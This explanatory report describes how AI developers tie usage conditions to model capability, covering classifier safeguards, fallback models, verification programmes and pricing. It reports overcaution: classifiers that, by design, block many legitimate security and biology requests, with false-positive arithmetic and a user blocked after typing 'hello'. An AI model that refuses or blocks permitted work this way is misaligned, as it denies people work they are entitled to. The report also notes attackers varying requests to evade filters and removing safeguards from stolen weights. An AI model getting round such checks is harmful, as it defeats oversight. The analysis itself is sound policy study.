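# Usage conditions attached to the most capable AI models: how they shape the product, its evaluation and its purchase

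## What does it mean to attach usage conditions to a model's capability level?

Usage conditions are the rules that come with access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model. They cover who may use it, for what, how it will respond to certain requests, what records the seller keeps, and when access can end. Nearly all commercial software comes with rules, but tying them to what the model can do is a newer practice. A developer may sell a less capable model to anyone with a credit card, and sell its most capable one with a filter over certain subjects, or only to customers whose identity and work it has checked. A capability tier is a level in a developer's range that has its own safeguards and access rules because of what the model can do.

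The clearest case is a model that Anthropic, an American AI company, put on sale under two names on 9 June 2026. The general public got Claude Fable 5, while a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software got Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with them, describes the pair as two configurations of a single model.

### Weights, configuration and product

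A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model responds to text. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, copy it or train it further. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights.

A configuration is a model's weights together with a particular set of safeguards. The important safeguards here are safeguard classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and responses and can stop the main model from answering. Fable 5 went on sale with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and a few other subjects. When a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, a handover called fallback.

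For Mythos 5 Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards, and "some" matters, because one set of weights can support more than two configurations. In its launch announcement Anthropic offered security partners a version without the cyber safeguards, and planned another for biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber ones still on. (The announcement refers to the biologists' version sometimes as Fable 5 and sometimes as Mythos 5, so the brand names are only a rough guide to the configuration.)

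The product a customer buys consists of a configuration, a price, a contract and rules of access, so one configuration can be sold as several products. At launch, developers and subscribers used Fable 5 with the same weights and classifiers but on different terms. Developers paid by the amount of text they processed, while subscribers had it at no extra cost until 22 June, after which Anthropic planned to charge them separately. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models* rules, the policies for its most capable models also apply on other companies' cloud platforms, so a customer cannot avoid the conditions by buying there.

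These levels are easy to confuse. For example, the claim that "the new Claude model can write a working attack on a piece of software" is true of the weights and of Mythos 5 as security partners receive it, but false of Fable 5 unless somebody gets past the classifiers.

### Five kinds of condition

The conditions themselves fall into five kinds.

1. Who may use the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* product page, only vetted security defenders and life scientists can get the current version of Mythos. A programme that relaxes restrictions for customers after such a check is known as trusted access.
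2. Which uses the seller forbids. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (the kind of document that the industry also calls an acceptable use policy), customers may not search a computer system for flaws without its owner's authorisation.
3. How the model behaves on certain requests. If a safeguard on the current Fable flags a biology question, the older Claude Opus 5 usually answers it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page.
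4. What data the seller keeps. By default Anthropic stores what Fable and Mythos customers send and receive for 30 days, so that it can monitor for misuse. Some business customers have exceptions.
5. Who may change or end access. If Anthropic suspects a customer of breaking its policy, it may slow, limit, suspend or terminate the service.

The seller does not always hold the fifth power alone. After the June launch, Anthropic suspended access to both models, then restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations once the US government approved. The kinds of condition also support one another. Anthropic wants the 30 days of records partly to catch attacks spread over many harmless-looking requests, and partly to find false positives, the legitimate requests that a classifier wrongly stops.

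Any of the five may be written into a contract or enforced by software. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, for example, bind business customers to the Usage Policy and to a list of supported countries. A customer can break these terms, and the seller has to notice the breach before it can impose a penalty. Software such as a classifier acts on the request itself, whatever the customer has promised.

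Classifiers can block work that the Usage Policy allows, and software cannot enforce some of the policy's rules. A security firm that tests a bank's systems with the bank's permission complies with the policy, but a classifier may block its requests because the classifier has no access to the signed agreement. Anthropic acknowledges that a block does not by itself mean that a user has broken the policy. A landlord who uses Claude to rank rental applications must have a qualified person review the ranking and must tell the applicants about the AI. Anthropic's software cannot detect whether either happens, so these requirements depend on the contract.

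Sometimes a developer enforces a condition through both contract and software. Anthropic's terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models when Anthropic added a classifier against work on frontier language models. Anthropic said that a contractual ban alone would favour the people most willing to break it, which is also the general argument for software enforcement. The general argument against it is that software can also block legitimate users, such as a bank's security tester.

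Vetting falls between the two. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), an early account of how developers could control access, distinguishes controls in the software from controls in the procedure by which people reach it. A developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or it could leave the model unchanged and reject applicants who plan to use it for diagnosis. The second method keeps the ability in the model, so it depends on the developer knowing its customers.

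### Why stronger models carry stricter conditions

Security and biology attract the strictest conditions because skill in either is dual use, meaning that the same ability can be used to protect or to harm. Finding flaws in software is the clearest example. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, does this. Given a program and a brief instruction, the model looks for likely weak points in the code, tests each one, and writes up what it finds together with a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. A defender sends the report to the program's maintainers and an attacker runs the exploit, but both want the same work from the model, so their requests can look identical.

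The same is true in biology. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of the outer shell of a virus commonly used to deliver gene therapy. The model beat specialised protein-prediction systems without any training for the task. This ability could help gene therapy but, as Anthropic pointed out, it also bears on the design of dangerous viruses.

Usage conditions matter little while a model is weak. Their importance depends on uplift, the field's term for how much a model adds to what a person could already do. When Anthropic introduced strict weapons-related filters in 2025, it meant them to block long, connected assistance that a search engine cannot give. A model that can sustain such assistance is by definition more capable. Anthropic deliberately did not aim to block questions such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, because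 the answer is commonly available.

Tests have already demonstrated capabilities that an attacker could use. Mosk cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The test networks had no active defenders, so a well-guarded company would be a harder target.

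Mosk offers the best evidence so far on how access affects defenders. He compared the large firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed in their software, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, and the number exploited did not rise. These results call for caution because Anthropic chose the firms, the main comparison group works under different disclosure rules, and nobody can count the flaws that remain undiscovered. Still, they strongly suggest that access benefited defenders, even if the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

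As a model improves, giving everyone access to one of its abilities becomes more dangerous, but withholding that ability entirely becomes more wasteful. Usage conditions let the seller give the ability only to some people, or give everyone the model without it.

Usage conditions also let the seller decide who gets access. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that although a closed release can limit misuse, it leaves the defensive gains narrow and dependent on one vendor's private choices. The independent researchers who look for flaws in other companies' software had no access to Mythos Preview. Mosk found that those who had worked only on code from the firms given access reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and moved their efforts to other companies' products.

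### From GPT-2 to Project Glasswing

The main ideas date from before 2025. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model for fear of spam, fake news and impersonation, and would publish a much smaller one. In May it published a somewhat larger version and shared the two largest with selected partners. OpenAI called this gradual publication staged release. It eventually published the full weights (*GPT-2 1.5B release*), and later said it had done so because it had not observed significant misuse (OpenAI, 2024). The condition in this case was a delay, and once it ended OpenAI could not withdraw the model.

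When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights on its own servers and sold access through an API, which lets a customer's program send text and receive text back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the revenue would pay for research, the models were too large for most customers to run, and the company could respond to misuse by adjusting or ending access. It approved customers and applications one by one. OpenAI's motives were both commercial and protective, and outsiders have had trouble separating the two ever since.

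The interface makes most later conditions possible. Whoever holds the weights can often remove the safeguards, as OpenAI acknowledged in 2024. Shevlane called the alternative structured access, in which customers use the tool without possessing it, and compared it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. His example of a failed half-measure is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft worried about offensive output. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model didn't work without that code, but users who found a substitute online had full use of it. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and observed that large companies were keeping their powerful systems towards the closed end.

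These arrangements lacked an explicit link between a measured ability and a required protection. Anthropic put one into practice in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* states that more capable models warrant stronger protections, and the company's policy sets thresholds at which the stronger protections become compulsory. Under ASL-3, Anthropic added classifiers meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights, because a thief who obtained them could run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic applied the standard as a precaution, without having established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, so the protections were tied to suspected capability as much as to proven capability. Under its safeguards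 plan, Anthropic also allows some users to access models whose output these classifiers do not restrict.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to partners in a programme, also called Project Glasswing, for defensive work on their own and open-source software. The twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, were mostly very large American companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic said that a wider release of models this strong would have to wait for better safeguards.

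In the same month, OpenAI began to offer a more permissive security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, as Axios reported in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. It planned to extend access to thousands of individuals after identity checks. One of its researchers, Fouad Matin, told reporters that nobody should be "in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Both companies were restricting which customers could use a dangerous capability, but they disagreed about how many could be trusted with it.

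### One price, two sets of abilities

At first, restricted access also had its own price. Once their free credits ran out, Glasswing partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview (tokens are the word fragments that sellers count to measure use). Two months later, Anthropic had the safeguards it wanted and began selling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at identical prices. Their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both start at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

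Suppose that an online shop pays this price for Fable 5.2 and a bank's security team, after vetting, pays it for Mythos 5.2. For most work the shop loses nothing. At the June launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback and that Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos in those sessions. Now suppose that both customers submit their own payment software and ask for a flaw that an intruder could exploit. The bank gets an answer from Mythos, the strongest security model that Anthropic sells. If the classifier flags the shop's request, the shop gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. The shop is then denied a capability that the bank receives, even though both requests were legitimate and both customers paid the same rate for the same weights.

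## Which conditions do the most capable models carry now?

The online shop that could not get help with its payment software has more choices in December 2026 than it would have had in June. If its staff regularly do security work, it can apply to Anthropic for the model that the bank uses. It can also apply to OpenAI, but the approval level OpenAI recommends to most security teams would not change how the company's newest flagship model handles the request. Or the shop can download another company's model and run it on its own servers, where no seller's filter applies.

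The table compares these options, using the terms Anthropic and OpenAI set for their own models. Anthropic has two trusted access programmes, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI's programme for security work is Daybreak, which has two levels, Blue and Red. Dollar prices are per million tokens of input and output.

| Model | Open to whom | Restricted subjects | What happens to a restricted request | How restrictions are lifted | Price or plan |
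|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Paying subscribers and developers | Offensive security, much of biology and chemistry, some work on frontier language models | An older Opus model usually answers | Verification for security or life sciences, which opens Mythos | $8 / $40 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Vetted security workers and life scientists | Whatever the customer's approval does not cover | Block or refusal | A higher tier, or the other programme | $8 / $40 |
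| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | General public | Most specialist security work, some biology | Block, or a switch to another model | Cyber Verification Program, for security only | Paid plan needed for verified access |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | General customers | High-risk security work | Refusal, block, delay or a fallback model | Daybreak Red, for organisations only | Depends on account and plan |
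| GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI) | Daybreak Red organisations with a further approval | Work outside the approved scope | Refusal or error | No higher level | A purchase alone does not secure access |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Amazon Ergo, Mistral Large 4 | Anyone who downloads the weights | Any uses that the licence forbids | The seller cannot block it on the customer's machine | The customer controls the software | Customer pays for the computing |

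### Anthropic's public models

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The two are again the same model at the same price, which is a fifth below the $10 and $50 that Anthropic charged for Fable 5.1.

Fable's restrictions cover four kinds of request, which Anthropic lists in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Offensive security work, such as writing malware, goes to Claude Opus 4.8. Much of biology, including virology, toxicology and drug design, goes to the newer Claude Opus 5. A few tasks in building frontier language models, such as designing specialised chips, also go to Opus 5. If somebody tries to extract Fable's reasoning, no model answers.

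Anthropic deliberately makes these restrictions broad and advises against using Fable for professional biology research or drug development. A drug company that buys Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, is therefore buying it for its other work.

Anthropic reported in *Made with Fable 5.1* that its newest cyber safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives than before, partly because it now let Fable look for software flaws, though not write exploits for them. Some of that drop therefore comes from a more lenient rule, not a more accurate classifier. For the shop, Fable may help to find a flaw in the payment software but should not write an exploit to prove the flaw is real. Anthropic still tells people who use Fable 5.2 for security to expect frequent fallbacks.

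The restrictions now also apply to models well below the top of the range. In October, Anthropic widened its security programme and said that Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 also block most cyber work by default (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). This must mean most specialist work, because Anthropic also says that anyone can use its public models to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts.

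Anthropic's test results suggest why it restricts Opus. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 81.3% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, while Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations could use, scored 78.3%. Opus 5.5 also scored higher on protein design, 82.6% to 79.1%. A model on general sale had overtaken the restricted one in the subjects that justified the restriction, so rules that applied only to Mythos would not have covered Opus 5.5.

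### What verification requires and what it lifts

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.2. Until October, it had one tier and covered only Opus and Sonnet models.

Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply for it, including bug bounty hunters, who earn money by reporting flaws to the companies responsible. Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission, and it includes writing exploits. Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight software and the networks through which banks transfer money. Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to use Defense Access, and running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company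 for Specialized Access.

An individual must show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration details and attests that it uses multi-factor login and replaces its API keys (the credentials its programs use) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 Anthropic will also require a phishing-resistant login method and stop accepting long-lived keys. The login and key requirements exist because a thief who takes over a verified account gets its permissions too.

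Red Team applicants must also have background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic, and must prove that they do this work. A testing firm can point to a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without such a credential needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a redacted report or client reference. Anthropic caps Red Team Access at 75 users per organisation and Specialized Access at 25, and it reviews every Specialized application with the US government. It aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, although demand has slowed Red Team decisions.

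Approval covers only work on the customer's own systems and independent bug hunting. A testing firm with Red Team Access therefore needs a second approval to use the model for clients, which is presumably most of its business. Under this second approval, the firm's staff usually operate Claude themselves, and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let clients prompt the model directly. It forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion and attacks that knock a service offline, and warns that its classifiers may block permitted work.

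The security programme lifts only the cyber safeguards. For example, a drug company's security team with Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2 to take apart malware, but if a chemist borrows the account to ask about a toxic compound, the biology safeguards still apply. The chemist needs the Life Sciences Verification Program.

That programme is newer. When Anthropic published *Expanding support for scientists* in late August, it still limited biologists and chemists to Opus-class models. It then developed a programme with the US government for access to the advanced biology abilities of Mythos 5.1, and life scientists can now apply for access to those of Mythos 5.2. Neither programme is meant for people who build language models, so verification does not help a customer whose work on training systems triggers Fable's third restriction.

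Some customers can use Mythos only for particular tasks. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic announced that customers on its Enterprise plans could use the model inside Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests patches. Claude Security now runs on Mythos 5.2. This arrangement restricts the task instead of the subject or the person, and it suits a company like the shop, which wants its own code checked and doesn't need a general security assistant.

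All these terms apply to models already on sale. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Fable 5.2 stays on sale. The pause concerns general release, so it seems Anthropic could still offer a new model to vetted customers only, as it did with Mythos Preview.

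### OpenAI's path from Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. In April it added tiers that gave users stronger abilities if they passed stricter checks. Axios reported that month that some security partners had found OpenAI's models refused legitimate questions. By June the programme had three levels. Everyone got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders got the same model with more precise safeguards, and a smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks. OpenAI considered the middle level right for most defenders.

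The middle level corresponds roughly to today's Daybreak Blue, and the top one to Daybreak Red. Blue still reduces refusals on GPT-5.5 and some later models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol a Blue customer gets the same standard safeguards as someone who never applied. Reduced refusals on those two models require Red, which individuals cannot apply for. In June a verified individual could get relaxed safeguards on OpenAI's main model, but in December the same person has to use an older model to get them. OpenAI has said it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue.

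By default, a GPT-6.2 Astra customer can expect help with secure code review, threat modelling (working out how somebody might attack a system) and patching. The model may refuse riskier requests, and OpenAI's systems may also block them, slow them down or send them to a fallback model.

Red gives an organisation access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model. To use GPT-6 Cyber, the organisation needs a further approval and must register the network addresses it will connect from. OpenAI states that no contract or purchase guarantees any of this access.

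OpenAI puts unusual weight on account security for individuals. An applicant needs a paid plan, an identity check, proof of being at least 18, and a physical security key, which is a small device that confirms a login using a secret nobody can copy. A passkey saved on a phone does not count. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to comply. Anyone who later switches off the required account protection can lose approval and must then repeat the identity check. Organisations go through a separate review.

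Approval alone does not change how a model behaves. On the API, an owner of the organisation must first turn on Daybreak for a specific project (a separate workspace with its own keys) other than the default one. Each request must then include a setting that names Blue or Red to get the reduced refusals. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user turns on a switch that is off by default.

These steps let a company keep the relaxed version away from most of its staff and from software that its customers use, as Daybreak's rules require. They also mean that the safeguards can change from one request to the next, so a company can get the wrong version by mistake. An engineer at an approved company who forgets the setting will get standard safeguards on GPT-6.1 Terra. Requests to Terra through Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's interfaces for developers, get standard safeguards even if the company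 is approved.

OpenAI handles biology separately, as Anthropic does. In June 2026, its *Life science research special access program* let selected institutions with service agreements get more detailed answers in dual-use areas. OpenAI reviewed their biosafety, security and intended use. It conceded that its standard safeguards could cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

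### Buying through Google, Microsoft or Amazon

Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop their own models, sell Claude through their cloud services and help apply Anthropic's conditions there. A Google Cloud customer who wants verified access on Google's Agent Platform must accept a safety addendum and turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location. On Microsoft Foundry, the customer deploys a Claude model and then links the subscription to Anthropic's verification portal. Mythos becomes available on the cloud services about five business days after approval.

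Amazon's Bedrock service is the exception, because it does not yet support the human review of safety alerts that Anthropic's security programme requires by default. For now, only customers with an exemption from Anthropic's data retention rule can use the programme on Bedrock. Bedrock also offers Daybreak, but with models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 generation. A company that has passed every check may therefore get less from one cloud than from another.

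### Models that customers can download

All the arrangements described so far depend on the seller controlling how the model runs. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Amazon's Ergo and Mistral Large 4 come with downloadable weights. Their licences may forbid some uses, but a customer that runs the weights on its own machine decides which safeguards to keep. The developer does not see the requests or answers, so it would have to learn of a breach from somebody else. It could then sue, but it would have no account to suspend.

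The difference depends more on who runs the model than on which company made it. A cloud company that hosts Ergo can filter requests and check customers' identities much as Anthropic does. Many customers will prefer a host, since large models need expensive hardware. But unlike a Fable customer, an Ergo customer who dislikes the host's conditions can take the weights elsewhere.

Downloadable models also limit what the conditions on closed models can achieve. If an attacker can download a model that writes good exploits, a filter on Fable hardly affects the attacker but still inconveniences the shop. The safety case for Anthropic's and OpenAI's restrictions therefore depends on how far ahead their models are of downloadable ones in the restricted subjects.

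### Restricting the subject or the person

Fable's classifiers restrict a subject for everyone. Customers don't have to prove anything, and the restriction works just as well against an attacker with a clean record. The drawback is that honest users, such as a chemist at a drug company, face the same restriction as any stranger.

Verification can give the chemist access, but safety then depends on whether the seller has judged the applicant correctly and whether the applicant keeps control of the account. OpenAI has already had trouble judging applicants. It found a technical fault in its verification process, withdrew access from the affected Blue accounts, apologised and told their owners to apply again. The security keys deal with the risk that an applicant loses control of the account.

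Verification also favours people who hold certain credentials or are in certain regions, whereas subject filters block everyone. Researchers in some regions cannot use Daybreak, however good they are. A testing firm founded six months ago cannot join Anthropic's Red Team tier unless it already holds a credential such as a catalogue credit.

In April, Axios described OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, as moving from limiting what models do to checking who uses them. Both companies now filter certain subjects by default and make exceptions for people they have checked. Combining the two is sensible because filters are the only protection against strangers, and the companies can't recognise defenders without checking them.

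The two companies have nearly swapped positions on access for individuals. An independent researcher who passes Anthropic's check can use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work, even on the cheapest paid plan, where it requires separately bought usage credits. One who passes OpenAI's check gets GPT-6.2 Astra with the same safeguards as everybody else. The bug hunters whom Anthropic shut out in the spring now have better access to its strongest model than to OpenAI's, even though an OpenAI researcher had objected to picking winners and losers.

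## How does a restriction work while the model is running, and whom does it stop?

Suppose the online shop stays with Claude Fable 5.2. One of its developers finds a suspicious line in the payment code, gives the file to the model and asks for a working exploit, hoping to convince a manager that the flaw is real. Anthropic reserves exploit writing for Mythos, so Fable should not answer. To recognise such a request, the software that enforces this rule has to check every request, including the great majority that have nothing to do with security.

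### From request to answer

Anthropic's technical report on Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage check for security-related content. A probe screens all traffic by monitoring the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Anything the probe flags as related to security goes to a separate AI model trained to classify conversations, and the system combines the two results to determine whether to block. This presumably saves Anthropic the cost of running the larger classifier on every conversation.

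Anthropic trained the security classifier on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks generated by its automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks that the model carries out on its own, because those make large-scale abuse possible. The biology classifier learns from a written set of rules that separates restricted from permitted content, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains.

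The checks cover everything the model reads, not just what the user types. Anthropic lists memory from earlier conversations, files, web search results and content from connected services. The shop's developer could therefore ask a harmless question about a folder and be blocked because one file in it contains malware left over from an old break-in.

If the request passes, Fable answers as usual. If the classifier blocks it in one of Anthropic's apps, the app sends the same request to an Opus model, shows a notice and labels the answer with that model's name. The conversation stays on Opus until the user selects Fable again, but the original request remains in the conversation and can trigger another block. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose another model. Opus has its own safeguards, so the developer may not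 get an exploit from either model.

On the API, a second model answers a refused request only if the customer has set this up. Otherwise, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the customer's program receives an ordinary response that gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping, usually with a category such as "cyber" and a short explanation. This response counts as a success, so a company that builds Fable into its own product and monitors only for errors could be sending its customers blank answers without knowing it.

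A developer can prevent this by setting up a fallback, either letting Anthropic choose the model or naming up to three to try in order. The fallback doesn't cover everything the program does. If the model delegates part of a job to another AI agent, for example, that agent's requests need their own fallback.

Fable can also decline a request itself, even when no classifier blocks it. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* distinguishes the two cases, although both produce the same "refusal". The model's own refusals seem to be rare. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without its classifiers on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, in seven languages, the model refused none of them through the API and 0.34% in the consumer app. The test was not specific to security or biology work, but it suggests that when legitimate users are blocked often, classifiers cause most of the blocks.

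### Blocks midway through an answer, and who pays

The classifiers check Fable's output as well as its input, so they can block an answer partway through. If the customer's program receives the answer piece by piece and has a fallback model, that model continues from the text so far, and a marker shows where the models switched. If the program has a fallback but waits for the whole answer, it receives only a new answer from the second model. Without a fallback, the program is left with a partial answer, which Anthropic advises developers to discard. In each case the customer pays for the input and for whatever Fable had written before the block.

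When the block comes before Fable has written anything, the charge depends on the subject.

| Subject of the blocked request | Model that answers in the apps | Charge for a block before any output |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive security | Opus 4.8 | None |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 5 | Input tokens at Fable's rate |
| Building frontier language models | Opus 5 | Input tokens at Fable's rate |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | None | Input tokens at Fable's rate |

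A chemist at a drug company might send Fable 5.2 100,000 tokens of papers with a question about a toxic compound. If the classifier blocks the request at once, the company still owes 80 cents, even though Fable never began an answer. It then pays separately for the answer from Opus, at Opus's price. Anthropic gives a credit, but it covers only the extra cost of loading the conversation into Opus's cache (a store of text that the model has already processed). The shop's developer pays nothing for the blocked exploit request, but the request still counts toward the shop's rate limit, the cap on how much a customer can send in a given time.

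Anthropic says it charges for these blocks to disrupt large-scale attempts to bypass its safeguards. An attacker who sends thousands of variations on a forbidden request has to pay for each one. Anthropic charges only in subjects where it measures few false positives, which implies that false positives are more common in security.

This is reasonable, but a low number of false positives may mean either that the classifier is accurate or that few customers work in the subject. The help page refers to low false positive rates, while the developer documentation refers to low volumes, and a biologist who is blocked all day adds very little to the volume. Anthropic also restricts professional virology and drug design deliberately, so it would count a block on the chemist's question as correct, even though the block still hinders the chemist.

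Restrictions can also block developers who have no interest in restricted subjects. Many programs instruct a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic says these instructions are the usual cause of blocks for extracting reasoning. No other model handles the blocked requests, so the developer has to rewrite the instruction, perhaps to ask for a short explanation instead.

### What changed with Fable 5.2

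Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again names cybersecurity and biology as the subjects of Fable's strong safeguards, and the published rules have barely changed. The October version of Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* has the same restricted subjects, the same charging rules and the same fallback models for security and biology as the current version. The October version advised against using Fable 5 and 5.1 for professional biology research, and Anthropic has since extended that advice to 5.2.

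In October, attempts to extract the model's reasoning were among the requests that might fall back to Opus, but Fable now blocks them outright. The developer documentation applies this stricter rule to Fable 5.1 as well, so it was probably not introduced with the new model. The price cut affected the chemist more directly, since the blocked request would have cost a dollar on Fable 5.1.

### Why most blocks can fall on legitimate users

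A classifier can be very accurate and still mostly block customers with legitimate requests. Suppose customers send a million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. The classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000. It then blocks 990 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, so about 91% of the blocked requests are legitimate.

The cause is the base rate, the share of all requests that are malicious. Legitimate requests outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1 here, so wrongly blocking 1% of them produces more blocks than catching nearly every malicious one. An ordinary customer still has only a 1% chance of being blocked on any request, but someone at Anthropic who reviews a random blocked request has a 91% chance of finding a legitimate one.

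Even if the false positive rate in this example fell from 1% to 0.4%, the classifier would still block 3,996 legitimate requests, or 80% of all blocks. The rate would have to fall to 0.1% for the classifier to block about as many malicious requests as legitimate ones. Catching the last ten malicious requests would barely change the proportion, and making the classifier more sensitive to catch them would usually add false positives.

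Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that the classifier deliberately blocks so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Many of the blocks that users complained about were therefore deliberate, and a more accurate classifier would not have removed them unless Anthropic also narrowed the margin.

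The trade is worthwhile if the blocks prevent more harm than the false positives cause. In the example there are about ten false positives for every malicious request stopped. If each false positive costs a customer a dollar in lost time and a weaker answer, the classifier is worth using once the average stopped request would have done more than about ten dollars of damage. A serious cyberattack or a biological weapon would do far more than that. But a fair calculation counts only the damage that the block prevents, since many malicious requests would come to nothing and some attackers would get the same help from another model.

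### Why long tasks suffer more

People increasingly give models jobs that take many steps. To fix a bug, a model may read files, change the code, run tests and start again, and the classifier can trigger a block at any step. If the chance of a block is 0.2% at each step, a single question is blocked 0.2% of the time, but about 18% of 100-step tasks meet at least one block (1 − 0.998^100). For 500-step tasks, the share is about 63%.

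This calculation assumes that a block at one step does not change the chance of a block at the next. In practice it does, because a file that triggers the classifier usually stays in the conversation and can trigger it again. Blocks therefore cluster in some tasks. For the same average rate of blocks, fewer than 18% of tasks are interrupted, but those tasks are interrupted more often.

A block also affects the steps after it. In the apps, a conversation that has moved to Opus stays there until the user changes it back. On the API, a program that uses Anthropic's automatic fallback may keep sending requests to the second model for about an hour, which saves paying for attempts that would probably fail. If every task had 100 steps and each interrupted task finished on Opus, Opus would carry out about 9.5% of all steps, even though the classifier fires on only 0.2% of the steps it checks. A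 customer who chose Fable for long, difficult jobs, where Anthropic says it most outperforms the company's other models, could lose much of that advantage after one early block.

Without a fallback, the task may stop. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned test from June 2026, found that a block in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code produced an error that could halt the larger job the request belonged to. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* advised companies to send security work to Opus 4.8 from the start instead of waiting for Fable to hand it over partway through. The companies would get a weaker model, but they could plan for it.

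### Who gets blocked in practice

Anthropic's launch average, a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions, is a poor guide to how often customers in any one profession meet one. Consider a hypothetical group of 1,000 customers who each hold 100 sessions. Thirty work in biology and meet a fallback in every session, while the other 970 each meet one in only one session. The overall rate is just under 4%, within Anthropic's figure, but the thirty biologists are in effect buying Opus when they choose Fable.

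Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, had a similar experience. According to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, he reported that Claude Code switched to Opus on the first turn of essentially every session, including one in which the only user input was "hello!". The checks also cover material that the user has not typed, so something in the background may have triggered them, but that is a guess.

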